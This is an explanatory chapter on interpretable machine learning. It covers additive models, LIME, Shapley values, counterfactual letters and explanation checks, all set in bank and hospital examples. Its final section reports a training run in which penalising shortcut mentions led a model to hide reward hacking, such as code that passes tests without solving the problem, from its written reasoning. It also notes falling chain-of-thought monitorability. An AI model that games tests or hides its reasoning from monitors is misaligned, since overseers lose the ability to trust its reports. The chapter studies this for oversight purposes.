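E[y] is the expected outcome, here the probability of default. The x's are the inputs, each f is a curve, and β₀ is a baseline. The function g converts the probability to a scale on which contributions add up. For a yes-or-no outcome, that scale is usually the logarithm of the odds, and the same formula as before, 1/(1+e^−s), converts the total s back into a risk. A scorecard is a GAM in which every curve is a single step.

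To read the model, the loan officer finds the applicant's income on the horizontal axis of the income chart and reads off the height of the curve at that point. The officer then does the same for the other inputs and adds all the heights to the baseline.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used modern GAM, starts with a flat curve for each input. The program fits a very small decision tree to the model's remaining errors, using only the first input, and adds a fraction of that tree to the first curve. It does the same for each of the other inputs in turn, then repeats the cycle many times. Refitting the model on random samples of the data shows how much each curve varies. Developers can also add a few pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, and show each pair's joint effect in a heat map.

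### The pneumonia case

The best-known argument for readable models comes from an American project of the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

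Asthmatics with pneumonia really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. Sending them home on the advice of a model that had learned this pattern could have killed them. The team could have repaired the neural networks for asthma but could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received better care and so appeared to be at low risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression, a simpler model, for use on patients.

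Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted a GAM with some paired inputs to the project's data in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The data had 46 inputs for each of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a visible term that a doctor could delete or redraw. Two similar patterns, which the original project had missed, suggested that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the risk. The heart-rate curve looked odd too, and the data turned out to have no values between 40 and 120 because staff had entered normal rates as zero.

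The readable model was also slightly more accurate than a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and logistic regression. Its AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor, was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for the random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the danger, because the patients in the test set had received the same special care. Someone who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics had to spot it. Deleting the term may not fully fix the problem, because related inputs such as wheezing can reproduce part of the same pattern.

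### Concept bottleneck models

None of these three types works directly on a photograph or a scan, because a single pixel means nothing. In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network first estimates a short list of concepts that people have named, and a simple model then calculates the result from those estimates alone. For the hospital's head scans, the concepts might be "bright patch inside the skull", "brain pushed to one side" and "skull fracture", and a scorecard could turn the estimates into a probability of bleeding.

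Developers need training images that experts have labelled with both the diagnosis and every concept. They train the two stages one after the other or together. In use, a radiologist who sees a high estimate for "skull fracture" on an intact skull can set the estimate to zero and watch the result change.

The first stage is still as hard to read as any other network. Its concept estimates can also carry information that their names don't suggest. For example, tiny differences in the "fracture" estimate might reveal which scanner took the image, and the second stage might use that. Inspectors should test whether the estimates match what experts see rather than rely on the concepts' names.

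### Rudin's argument

In a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Rudin argues for using interpretable models whenever a decision could seriously harm someone, instead of following the common practice of building a black box and adding an explanation afterward.

Rudin's central objection is that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box in every case, the organisation could throw the black box away and use the explanation. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the reader doesn't know whether her case is one of them. Even an explanation that always agrees with the model may get the reasons wrong. In American crime data, age and criminal record correlate with race, so a simple formula that uses race can imitate a tool that doesn't. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it concluded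 from such a formula that COMPAS depended on race. Her criticism doesn't affect ProPublica's separate finding about unequal error rates.

Complicated models also lead to more clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three. And people struggle to combine a black box's output with what they know themselves. COMPAS leaves out how serious the current charge is, so the judge has to account for it, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a readable scoring sheet, they could see that it was left out.

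Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes predict better than readable models, at least for tables of data whose columns have a natural meaning. Her argument uses what she calls the Rashomon set, which contains all the models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. A finite set of training examples isn't enough to identify one correct model, so the Rashomon set is often large. A large and varied set probably includes some models that a simple formula can closely approximate. An accurate, readable model therefore probably exists, although finding it may take a lot of computing.

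Rudin's claim that a large set of accurate models includes a readable one is a conjecture. She presents it as a reason to look for readable models, not as proof that they exist, but she does give examples. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that told entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an additive model instead, which won a prize. She reports no difference in performance between readable and black-box models on the competition's data. In an earlier project on electrical failures in New York, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and correcting the data brought significant improvements.

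Cynthia Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were. The weaker rule seems easier to enforce, because regulators wouldn't have to decide what counts as "equally well", and companies would still have to try interpretable methods.

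### Objections

Images and text are the hardest cases for Rudin. She agrees that a short list of pixels would explain nothing, and points to networks that compare parts of a picture with typical parts of the training images. Such a network might identify a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. These networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. A person can see which throats the network treats as similar, but not what makes them similar. There is no comparable option for language, because scorecards and decision trees can't hold a conversation.

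A formula is also only as readable as its inputs. Suppose the provider adds a line to the bank's scorecard for "account stability", which another model computes from 2,000 transactions. The scorecard still looks simple, but the applicant can no longer check it. Large models are hard to read too. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to study in full, so they showed the six that mattered most for each patient.

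*No silver bullet* argues that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and that even models with that label need explaining. A decision tree with 200 leaves, for example, is hard to follow.

The Rashomon argument also has a drawback, because GAMs with similar accuracy can have very different curves (*Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, 2025). A bank with three equally accurate models could therefore give an applicant three different reasons for the same refusal, each true of its own model. It can choose the model its lending experts find most sensible, but it could also choose the one whose reasons look least objectionable.

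The most morally serious objection to readable models is that they can be less accurate. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* holds that they cannot adequately handle many real problems, and cites the view that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. If a black box really saves more lives, insisting on a readable model will lead to more deaths. But as the pneumonia case shows, a higher score on past data does not necessarily mean more lives saved.

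### How large is the accuracy gap?

Recent comparisons mostly find a small performance gap between interpretable and black-box models on ordinary tabular data. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) evaluated a new generation of generalized additive models (GAMs) in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) describe the results as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off.

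*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (September 2026) compared an EBM with black-box models for heart-disease screening. In the main comparison, the EBM scored 0.8430 and the best black box, a pretrained network called TabICL, scored 0.8440. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences below 0.005 as unimportant. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

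Neural networks with readable parts also come close to the accuracy of black boxes. *XNNTab* (2025) reports on a network that matched the standard black boxes on two datasets and fell slightly below XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, on three others. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), a modified TabICL reached 82.88% accuracy across 55 datasets, within 0.2% of the original. Its predictions are weighted averages of known outcomes, so a loan officer could see which past borrowers counted most, but not why the network treated them as similar to the applicant. The model is therefore only partly interpretable.

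Public rankings give a less favourable picture. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 types of model, including the EBM, on 51 datasets. Combinations of different models performed best overall, and pretrained networks did especially well on small datasets. By late 2026 the ranking had grown to 99 entries, with pretrained networks at the top. One of these networks, *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), ranks eleventh with a rating of 1,676, compared with 1,000 for a standard random forest. The ratings work as in chess, so this gap means that TabAbax should beat the random forest in about 98 comparisons out of 100. They measure how often a model wins, not by how much, so a model that is always slightly better would also get a high rating.

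The bank can't look up the best readable model either. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When the task was to predict a number, EBMs and a method that searches for formulas usually performed best. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, they found no consistent ranking, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would win. Methods designed to produce very small models took much longer to train. The study included no black boxes, so it did not measure how readable models compare with them. The bank has to try several readable models and at least one black box on its own records.

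### Whether readers catch mistakes

A readable model can still mislead the person using it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. Participants saw the same apartments and predictions, but the model used either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either the whole formula or only the result. The two-input formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

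The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group that worked without a model. Participants saw ten practice apartments and then twelve test apartments. For each test apartment, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the clear two-input model were best at guessing its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box, although most would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model priced it far too high. People who could see the model's formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003).

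A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw any model, and the difference disappeared. The researchers suspected that the figures in the formula had distracted people from the odd apartment, and tested this in a fourth experiment with 800 people. Without a warning, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less. When the screen warned them about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference was no longer significant.

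The participants were not estate agents, and the study tested one kind of model on one task, so an experienced loan officer might do better. The researchers themselves did benefit from having a readable model. They could see from the $350,000 in the formula where it would fail, and they designed an apartment to exploit that weakness. Auditors work in much the same way. Readable models may therefore help people who study them in advance more than people who see their output many times a day.

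### When to choose a readable model

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and moving to a complex one only if the gain is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. The bank can judge whether the gain is large enough by counting people. Suppose a black box makes the right decision for 20 more applicants in every 10,000. If the scorecard lets applicants and loan officers correct more than 20 wrong entries that the black box would have hidden, the scorecard gives better decisions overall.

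The case for a readable model is strongest under these conditions:

- A wrong decision does serious harm, and the person affected can contest it.
- The inputs are facts that people recognise and can check, and there are few enough of them to read.
- The records may contain errors, or patterns that reflect how people were treated in the past, as with asthma.
- The overseer often knows something relevant that the model doesn't.
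- The organisation has tested readable and black-box models on its own data and found little difference that matters in practice.
- It has experts who can define sensible inputs, question strange curves and spend time on the fitting.

The bank's loan decisions could meet all of these. The hospital's head-scan tool fails the second, because its inputs are pixels. The hospital could try a concept bottleneck model, but if that misses more bleeds than an ordinary network, the hospital has good reason to use the network and look for other ways to inspect it.

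## Explaining a model people cannot read

An organisation that keeps a model nobody can follow can still explain its outputs one at a time. A separate method produces these post-hoc explanations after the model is built, and many such methods need only black-box access. Suppose the bank's trials favoured its 20-input black box after all, and the bank now has to explain refusals. It should decide what the explanations are for, choose a method, check the method's fidelity (how closely its explanations match what the model does), and state what the explanations do not show.

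### What the explanation is for

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) asks researchers who study neural networks to name the problem, the audience and the decision that their findings should change, then to make the change themselves and measure the result. The bank can apply this by replacing the goal "explain the refusal", which is too vague to test, with "help the developer find out why self-employed applicants score badly". The second goal can be tested because the developer either finds the cause or doesn't.

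An explanation can help an applicant get a better decision next time (recourse) or get the past decision revoked (contestation). An applicant whose income is too low needs recourse, while one whose income figure is out of date needs contestation. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes both from justification, the question of whether anyone should use the model at all.

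### Local surrogate models (LIME)

A model that is complicated overall may behave simply around one case, much as a short stretch of a winding road is nearly straight. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea in LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME fits a small readable model, or surrogate, around a single case:

1. Make many altered copies of the case. For a text, delete random words. For a photograph, grey out random patches.
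2. Run every copy through the black box and record the output.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to those outputs.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, and πₓ weights each copy by its closeness to the case x. L is the weighted squared difference between the outputs of f and g, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g short.

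To test LIME, its three developers deliberately trained a bad model. In the model's 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. The developers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw which patches of the photographs LIME highlighted, three trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow. The change was large, although the experiment was small and lacked a comparison group that saw the photographs again without the highlighting.

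### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to models under the name SHAP, with the inputs as the team and the prediction as the winnings. The method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and notes how much the prediction moves when each input joins. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders:

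φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. There are n inputs in total, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Suppose a model uses only two facts and gives these risks of default:

| | Income not low | Low income |
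|---|---|---|
| No recent arrears | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Recent arrears | 0.30 | 0.60 |

An applicant has both a low income and recent arrears, so her risk is 0.60, which is 0.50 higher than for someone with neither. With two inputs there are only two orders:

| Order | Low income adds | Arrears add |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Arrears first | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.30 |

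Income receives 0.20 of the 0.50 rise and arrears 0.30. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that add up a share for each input, only Shapley values have these three properties: the shares sum exactly to the prediction, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination.

The sum does not show that the two factors interact. Low income alone adds 0.10 to the risk, and arrears alone add 0.20. The remaining 0.20 of the 0.50 increase appears only when both are present, and the method assigns half of it to each. In a second model with no such interaction, the risk is 0.10 with neither factor, 0.30 with low income alone, 0.40 with arrears alone and 0.60 with both. Its Shapley values are also 0.20 and 0.30, so the applicant's chart would be the same for both models. But if the bank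 lends only to people whose risk is below 0.25, she would get the loan without her arrears under the first model, where her risk would be 0.20, but not under the second, where it would be 0.30.

Under the first model, your risk would fall by 0.40 without the arrears, so it is a mistake to read "arrears: 0.30" as the size of that fall. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that give each input a share of the credit, Sarpong and Commey (2026) report that published papers contain this kind of mistake.

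The calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. The bank's 20 inputs form more than a million combinations, so a common version called KernelSHAP tries a sample of them and estimates the rest. For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP finds exact values without trying every combination.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. To find such a change, a program searches for altered data x′ that minimise

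λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the applicant's real data and y′ is the output she wants. The first term pulls the model's output towards y′, and the second keeps x′ close to x. The program raises λ until the output is close enough.

The distance d must put inputs on a common scale, because a change of one euro is not comparable to a change of one missed payment. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's typical spread (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results. If incomes typically lie €10,000 from the median, a change of €5,000 adds 0.5 to d. This distance tends to produce answers that change only a few inputs, which makes them easier to read.

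The bank could write to the applicant with a risk of 0.60: "With no missed payment in the past year, you would have received the loan." If she missed the payment nine months ago, she can pay on time for three more months and apply again. A higher income alone would lower her risk only to 0.30, so the letter should not suggest it. The Shapley chart doesn't show how either change would affect the bank's decision.

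An unrestricted search can produce nonsense. When Wachter and colleagues explained a network that predicted law students' grades, their first counterfactuals gave race, recorded as 0 or 1, values such as 0.3 and −0.4. After they allowed only 0 and 1, the counterfactuals for Black students included becoming white. This was useless as advice, but it showed that the model's treatment of those students depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of many ways to change the result.

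*Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) holds protected traits fixed when it computes advice for borrowers. It also counts how many inputs change and measures how closely the altered applicant resembles real people in the training data. A bank should also hold protected traits fixed when it prepares letters to borrowers, but an auditor looking for discrimination needs a separate run in which race and sex can vary.

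Even a sensible counterfactual may be hard to act on. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) recounts critics' objection that a counterfactual gives people a goal but no steps for reaching it. An applicant who changes employer to earn more also resets her time in the job, which may raise her risk again. The bank may also have retrained its model by the time she returns. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, point out that a change that works for one model can fail under another that is about as accurate. Their method looks for changes that work across a region of near-best models, which seems the right standard for advice that takes months to carry out.

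### Checking fidelity

A counterfactual is easy to check by running the altered application through the model and seeing whether the result changes. Explanations from LIME and SHAP are harder to check because nobody has a list of the correct shares of the result to assign to each input. Testers instead use the explanation to predict how the model will respond to a change, then make the change and see whether the prediction was right.

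One measure, infidelity, is the average squared gap between the predicted and the actual reaction. For the applicant's Shapley values:

| Factor removed | Predicted fall in risk | Actual fall | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Arrears | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The infidelity is about 0.007. It is zero for the second model, which has no interaction, so this check distinguishes two models that the chart could not. The result depends on which changes the tester tries. A tester who only removed both factors together would conclude that the explanation was perfect.

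A deletion test removes inputs in the order of importance that an explanation gives them. If the explanation is right, the model's output should fall faster than when the tester removes inputs at random. But an input with parts removed, such as a scan with grey holes in it, is unlike anything the model saw in training, and the output may fall for that reason alone. To rule this out, testers can remove the supposedly important inputs from all the data, train a new model, and see whether it loses more accuracy than a model trained on data with random inputs removed. Each comparison takes a new training run, so few people do this on a large scale.

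To test an explanation method against a known right answer, developers can add a shortcut to the training data, such as a code word that appears only in one class. They then confirm that the model uses the shortcut and check whether the explanation ranks it near the top. Sarpong and Commey advise using several tests, since the method that scores highest on one measure may score lowest on another.

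### When explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another.

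Krishna and colleagues' simplest measure of agreement between two explanations is the share of top features they have in common. If LIME and SHAP each list five reasons for a refusal and three appear on both lists, their agreement is 0.6. Other measures compare the order of the features and whether each one raises or lowers the output. The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

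When two explanation methods disagree, they are often measuring different things. Sarpong and Commey suggest first confirming that both explain the same output with the same features, then comparing what each treats as a missing input, then rerunning both with more samples. A difference counts as a real disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

The most important of these settings is usually the baseline, the case the method compares the applicant with. The worked example compared her with someone who had neither low income nor arrears. Suppose the bank instead compares her with a typical applicant from a poor district, who has a low income but no arrears. The method then starts from a risk of 0.20 and attributes the whole rise of 0.40 to arrears and none of it to income. Both calculations are correct, but a bank that would rather not mention income could pick the second. An auditor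 can detect this by recomputing the values with several reasonable baselines, and the bank should state which one it used.

Correlated inputs raise a similar problem. To treat an applicant's age as unknown, SHAP can substitute the ages of random applicants, which may create a 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience. It can instead substitute only ages that fit her other data, but these are difficult to estimate. The two versions can give very different values when inputs are strongly correlated. For tree-based models, Sarpong and Commey recommend using the first version by default and discussing the second where two inputs are strongly correlated.

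Even routine data preparation can change an explanation. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, grouped people's ages into bands and left the classifier unchanged. In all six set-ups, SHAP's value for age changed more than it did when Patel reran the method. SHAP values changed substantially in between 45% and 94% of cases, although the predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of the features hardly changed, which suggests that the order of reasons is safer to report than exact numbers. LIME was between 2.5 and 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP from one run to the next, and in four of the six set-ups, grouping ages changed its results no more than this noise did. Anyone who compares two explanations should therefore first rerun each method on the same case to see how much its results vary.

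An explanation can depend as much on the kind of model as on the explanation method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to different kinds of model that make the same predictions and finds that the explanations can differ, much as the reasons for a prediction can differ between equally accurate readable models.

### Image explanations that ignore the model

The usual way to explain a model's output for a scan or photograph is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested these maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrawing the map at each step. A network with random weights has lost everything it learned, so a map that explained the network should change completely.

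The maps changed for plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and for a method called GradCAM. Two popular alternatives, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps as before. These resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. A second check retrains the network on shuffled labels, so it can only memorise the training images, and again tests whether the map changes.

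A saliency map that neatly outlines a bleed on a scan would reassure a radiologist. But if the map still outlined the bleed after the developer had randomised the tool's weights, it would reflect the image rather than what the tool had learned.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the check depends on the images and the task. Guided Backprop passed when the paper used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. The hospital should therefore run the check on its own tool and scans. A pass rules out one serious fault, but the map may still be misleading in other ways.

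### Explanations that hide bias

A dishonest provider can make these explanations misleading. LIME and SHAP explain a model by testing it on artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real applicant. The provider can build a system that behaves harmlessly on those cases but applies a biased model to real applicants, so that the explanations describe the harmless behaviour. It can also run the explanation method on a different, fairer model, in which case the explanation may be perfectly faithful to a model the bank does not use.

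*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that post-hoc methods alone cannot close this gap. It recommends inspecting the weights directly or using a model with built-in explanations, rather than treating a post-hoc audit as a certificate of fairness.

An auditor can still make deception harder. She can run a sample of logged applications through the model the provider gave her and compare the scores with those on record. A mismatch means she has the wrong model or version. She can use only realistic artificial cases, which removes the difference the first trick depends on. Above all, she can count refusals by group among real applicants. Wachter and colleagues also expected large-scale statistics to reveal systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions.

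### What these explanations are good for

The case for using these explanations anyway is strongest in debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a model that classified online posts as Christian or atheist with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. Its accuracy on a new set of web pages was only 57%. People with no training in machine learning then used LIME's explanations to choose words to delete. After three rounds, the retrained models did much better on the new pages. The three rounds took each sequence of participants about 11 minutes in total.

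A developer can tolerate an unreliable explanation because she can test whatever it suggests. If LIME points to the headers, she can delete them and retrain the model, and if LIME was wrong, she has lost an afternoon. An applicant who receives a wrong explanation cannot test it this way and may spend a year following it.

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people contest decisions. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) consider a loan applicant who learns from LIME that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. This seems absurd and suggests that the model is wrong about some cases similar to hers. It does not establish that the model was wrong about her, so the bank could reasonably keep its decision.

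They argue that three other kinds of evidence should lead a bank, by its own standards, to reverse a refusal. The data may be wrong, as with the income of €31,000. The bank may have ignored a fact that outweighs the rest, such as a guarantor. Other equally well-supported models may disagree about this applicant, so the refusal depends on an arbitrary choice between models. The applicant can find the first two kinds herself if she sees her data and the list of inputs, but somebody has to train the other models to find the third.

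Huang and Grote also consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data, but they propose improving them by letting people test a limited number of their own. The woman with the wrong income could enter €42,000 and see whether the model accepts her. If it does, she can show the loan officer the result along with her payslip. This seems cheap, since the bank already has the software, and it would give her a little of the black-box access she lacks.

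These explanations are weakest at providing assurance, meaning grounds for confidence that a model is sound. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start with all the models that could have given an applicant her score and discard those that would have produced a different explanation. They call the explanation informative only if the remaining models can treat other applicants in fewer ways than the full set could. They prove that SHAP values fail this test for decision trees of unlimited size but pass it for shallow ones. No finite number of explanations solves the problem.

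The proofs concern what a reader can safely conclude when she knows almost nothing about the model. A real lending model may well be simpler than the worst case, but someone has to show that it is. Günther and colleagues suggest supplying extra information, such as a limit on how sharply the model's output can change. They consider the problem less serious in debugging than in legal or safety-critical uses, where people expect an explanation to be reliable.

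The bank should therefore state the explanation's limits alongside it. Under the Shapley chart, it could print: "This chart compares you with an applicant who has neither a low income nor recent arrears. It does not show what would happen if only one of these changed, or that either of them causes people to default."

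## Inspecting a language model

LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual letters suit a model with a fixed list of inputs. A large language model accepts any text and writes text in response, and its response to the same request often varies. Suppose the bank also uses one to read each application file and draft a summary for the loan officer. One summary calls an applicant's income "irregular", although her statements show the same amount arriving every month. The officer can correct the sentence, but somebody has to inspect the model to find out why it wrote that and whether it makes similar mistakes about other applicants.

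### What an inspector can examine

The transcript is the text that went into the model and the text that came out. Here it consists of the bank's standing instructions (the system prompt), the application file and the summary. For an agent, it also includes the tool calls and their results. Many models also write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer. As a model processes and produces text, it computes activations, which are thousands of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word).

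| Material | Access | Skill | Who at the bank could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Black-box access and the saved instructions | Ordinary reading, knowledge of lending | Loan officer, compliance officer |
| Written reasoning | The provider must show it, preferably in full | The same, plus some knowledge of how the provider trained the model | The same people, if the provider agrees |
| Activations | White-box access | Machine learning, specialised software, experience of the tools' mistakes | A developer or specialist auditor |

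Few people can work with activations. Orgad and colleagues point out that the methods require a deep understanding of a model's internals, and that most require direct access to its weights and activations. The companies that make the most capable models often don't share these, so a bank that rents such a model over the internet can't examine its activations, however skilled its staff are.

### Written reasoning

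Written reasoning is the closest thing to an inside view that most people can read. If the reasoning behind the summary includes "she is freelance, so her income probably varies", the loan officer sees the mistake at once. The text can also be part of the calculation. A model writes one token at a time, using everything it has written so far, so on a long problem it can store intermediate results in the text, where a reader can follow them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore calls written reasoning a unique but imperfect and possibly fragile opportunity to look for signs that a system intends to misbehave.

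A model's written reasoning may leave out things that influence its answer. Researchers often test for this by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B, and then removing it. If the answer changes, the hint influenced it, whether or not the reasoning mentions the hint. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, also found unfaithful reasoning in cases without planted hints.

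Training can make the problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn a good score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which come from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

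During that run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model had greatly improved. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts by the end (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

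Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An inspector who plans to rely on written reasoning should ask the provider whether any part of training rewarded or penalised that reasoning. The provider may not know, because a penalty can be applied by mistake, as Google's was.

Lindsey expects written reasoning to become less informative and points to two recent models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques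 could degrade as AI develops.

Written reasoning is therefore more useful for finding possible problems than for ruling them out. The sentence about freelancers gives the bank a possible cause to test. If the reasoning had contained nothing odd, the bank would have learned much less, because the model could have relied on the same assumption without writing it down.

### Turning activations into words

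Activation-reading tools try to recover what a model leaves out of its text. Three common types produce labels, answers to questions, and free descriptions.

**Sparse autoencoders** break each activation into a few recurring patterns, called features:

1. Run a large amount of text through the model and record its activations.
2. Train a small network to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few patterns from a long list.
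3. Look at the passages in which each pattern is strongest and give it a label. Another language model usually does this.
4. For a new transcript, list the strongest patterns at each token with their labels.

In symbols, the network approximates an activation a as

a ≈ b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₘdₘ

Each d is a pattern, each c is the strength of that pattern in this activation, and b is a constant. There may be tens of thousands of patterns. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation plus a penalty on the strengths, so that nearly all the strengths are zero. The reader might then see "regulatory frameworks" near the top of a list of 15 pattern labels. The list doesn't show what the model did with that concept, and a label may fit only some of the passages that activate the pattern.

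An **activation oracle** is a language model trained to answer plain-English questions about another model's activations, which it takes as input. Its training includes questions with known answers and predicting the text before or after the passage that produced the activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to help a user guess the word "tree" without ever writing it. The oracle identified the word from the model's activations.

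*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may also reach a right answer just by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations. In that case, the inspector could have got the same answer by reading the transcript.

**Natural-language autoencoders**, the tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built, write a description without waiting for a question. They use three copies of the same language model:

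1. The original copy processes a text, and the developers record an activation.
2. A second copy, the verbaliser, turns that activation into a written description.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
4. The developers score how close the rebuilt activation is to the original, and train the second and third copies to improve the score.

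The idea is that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of the same information. But the score depends only on the rebuilt numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret, although the descriptions became more informative in practice.

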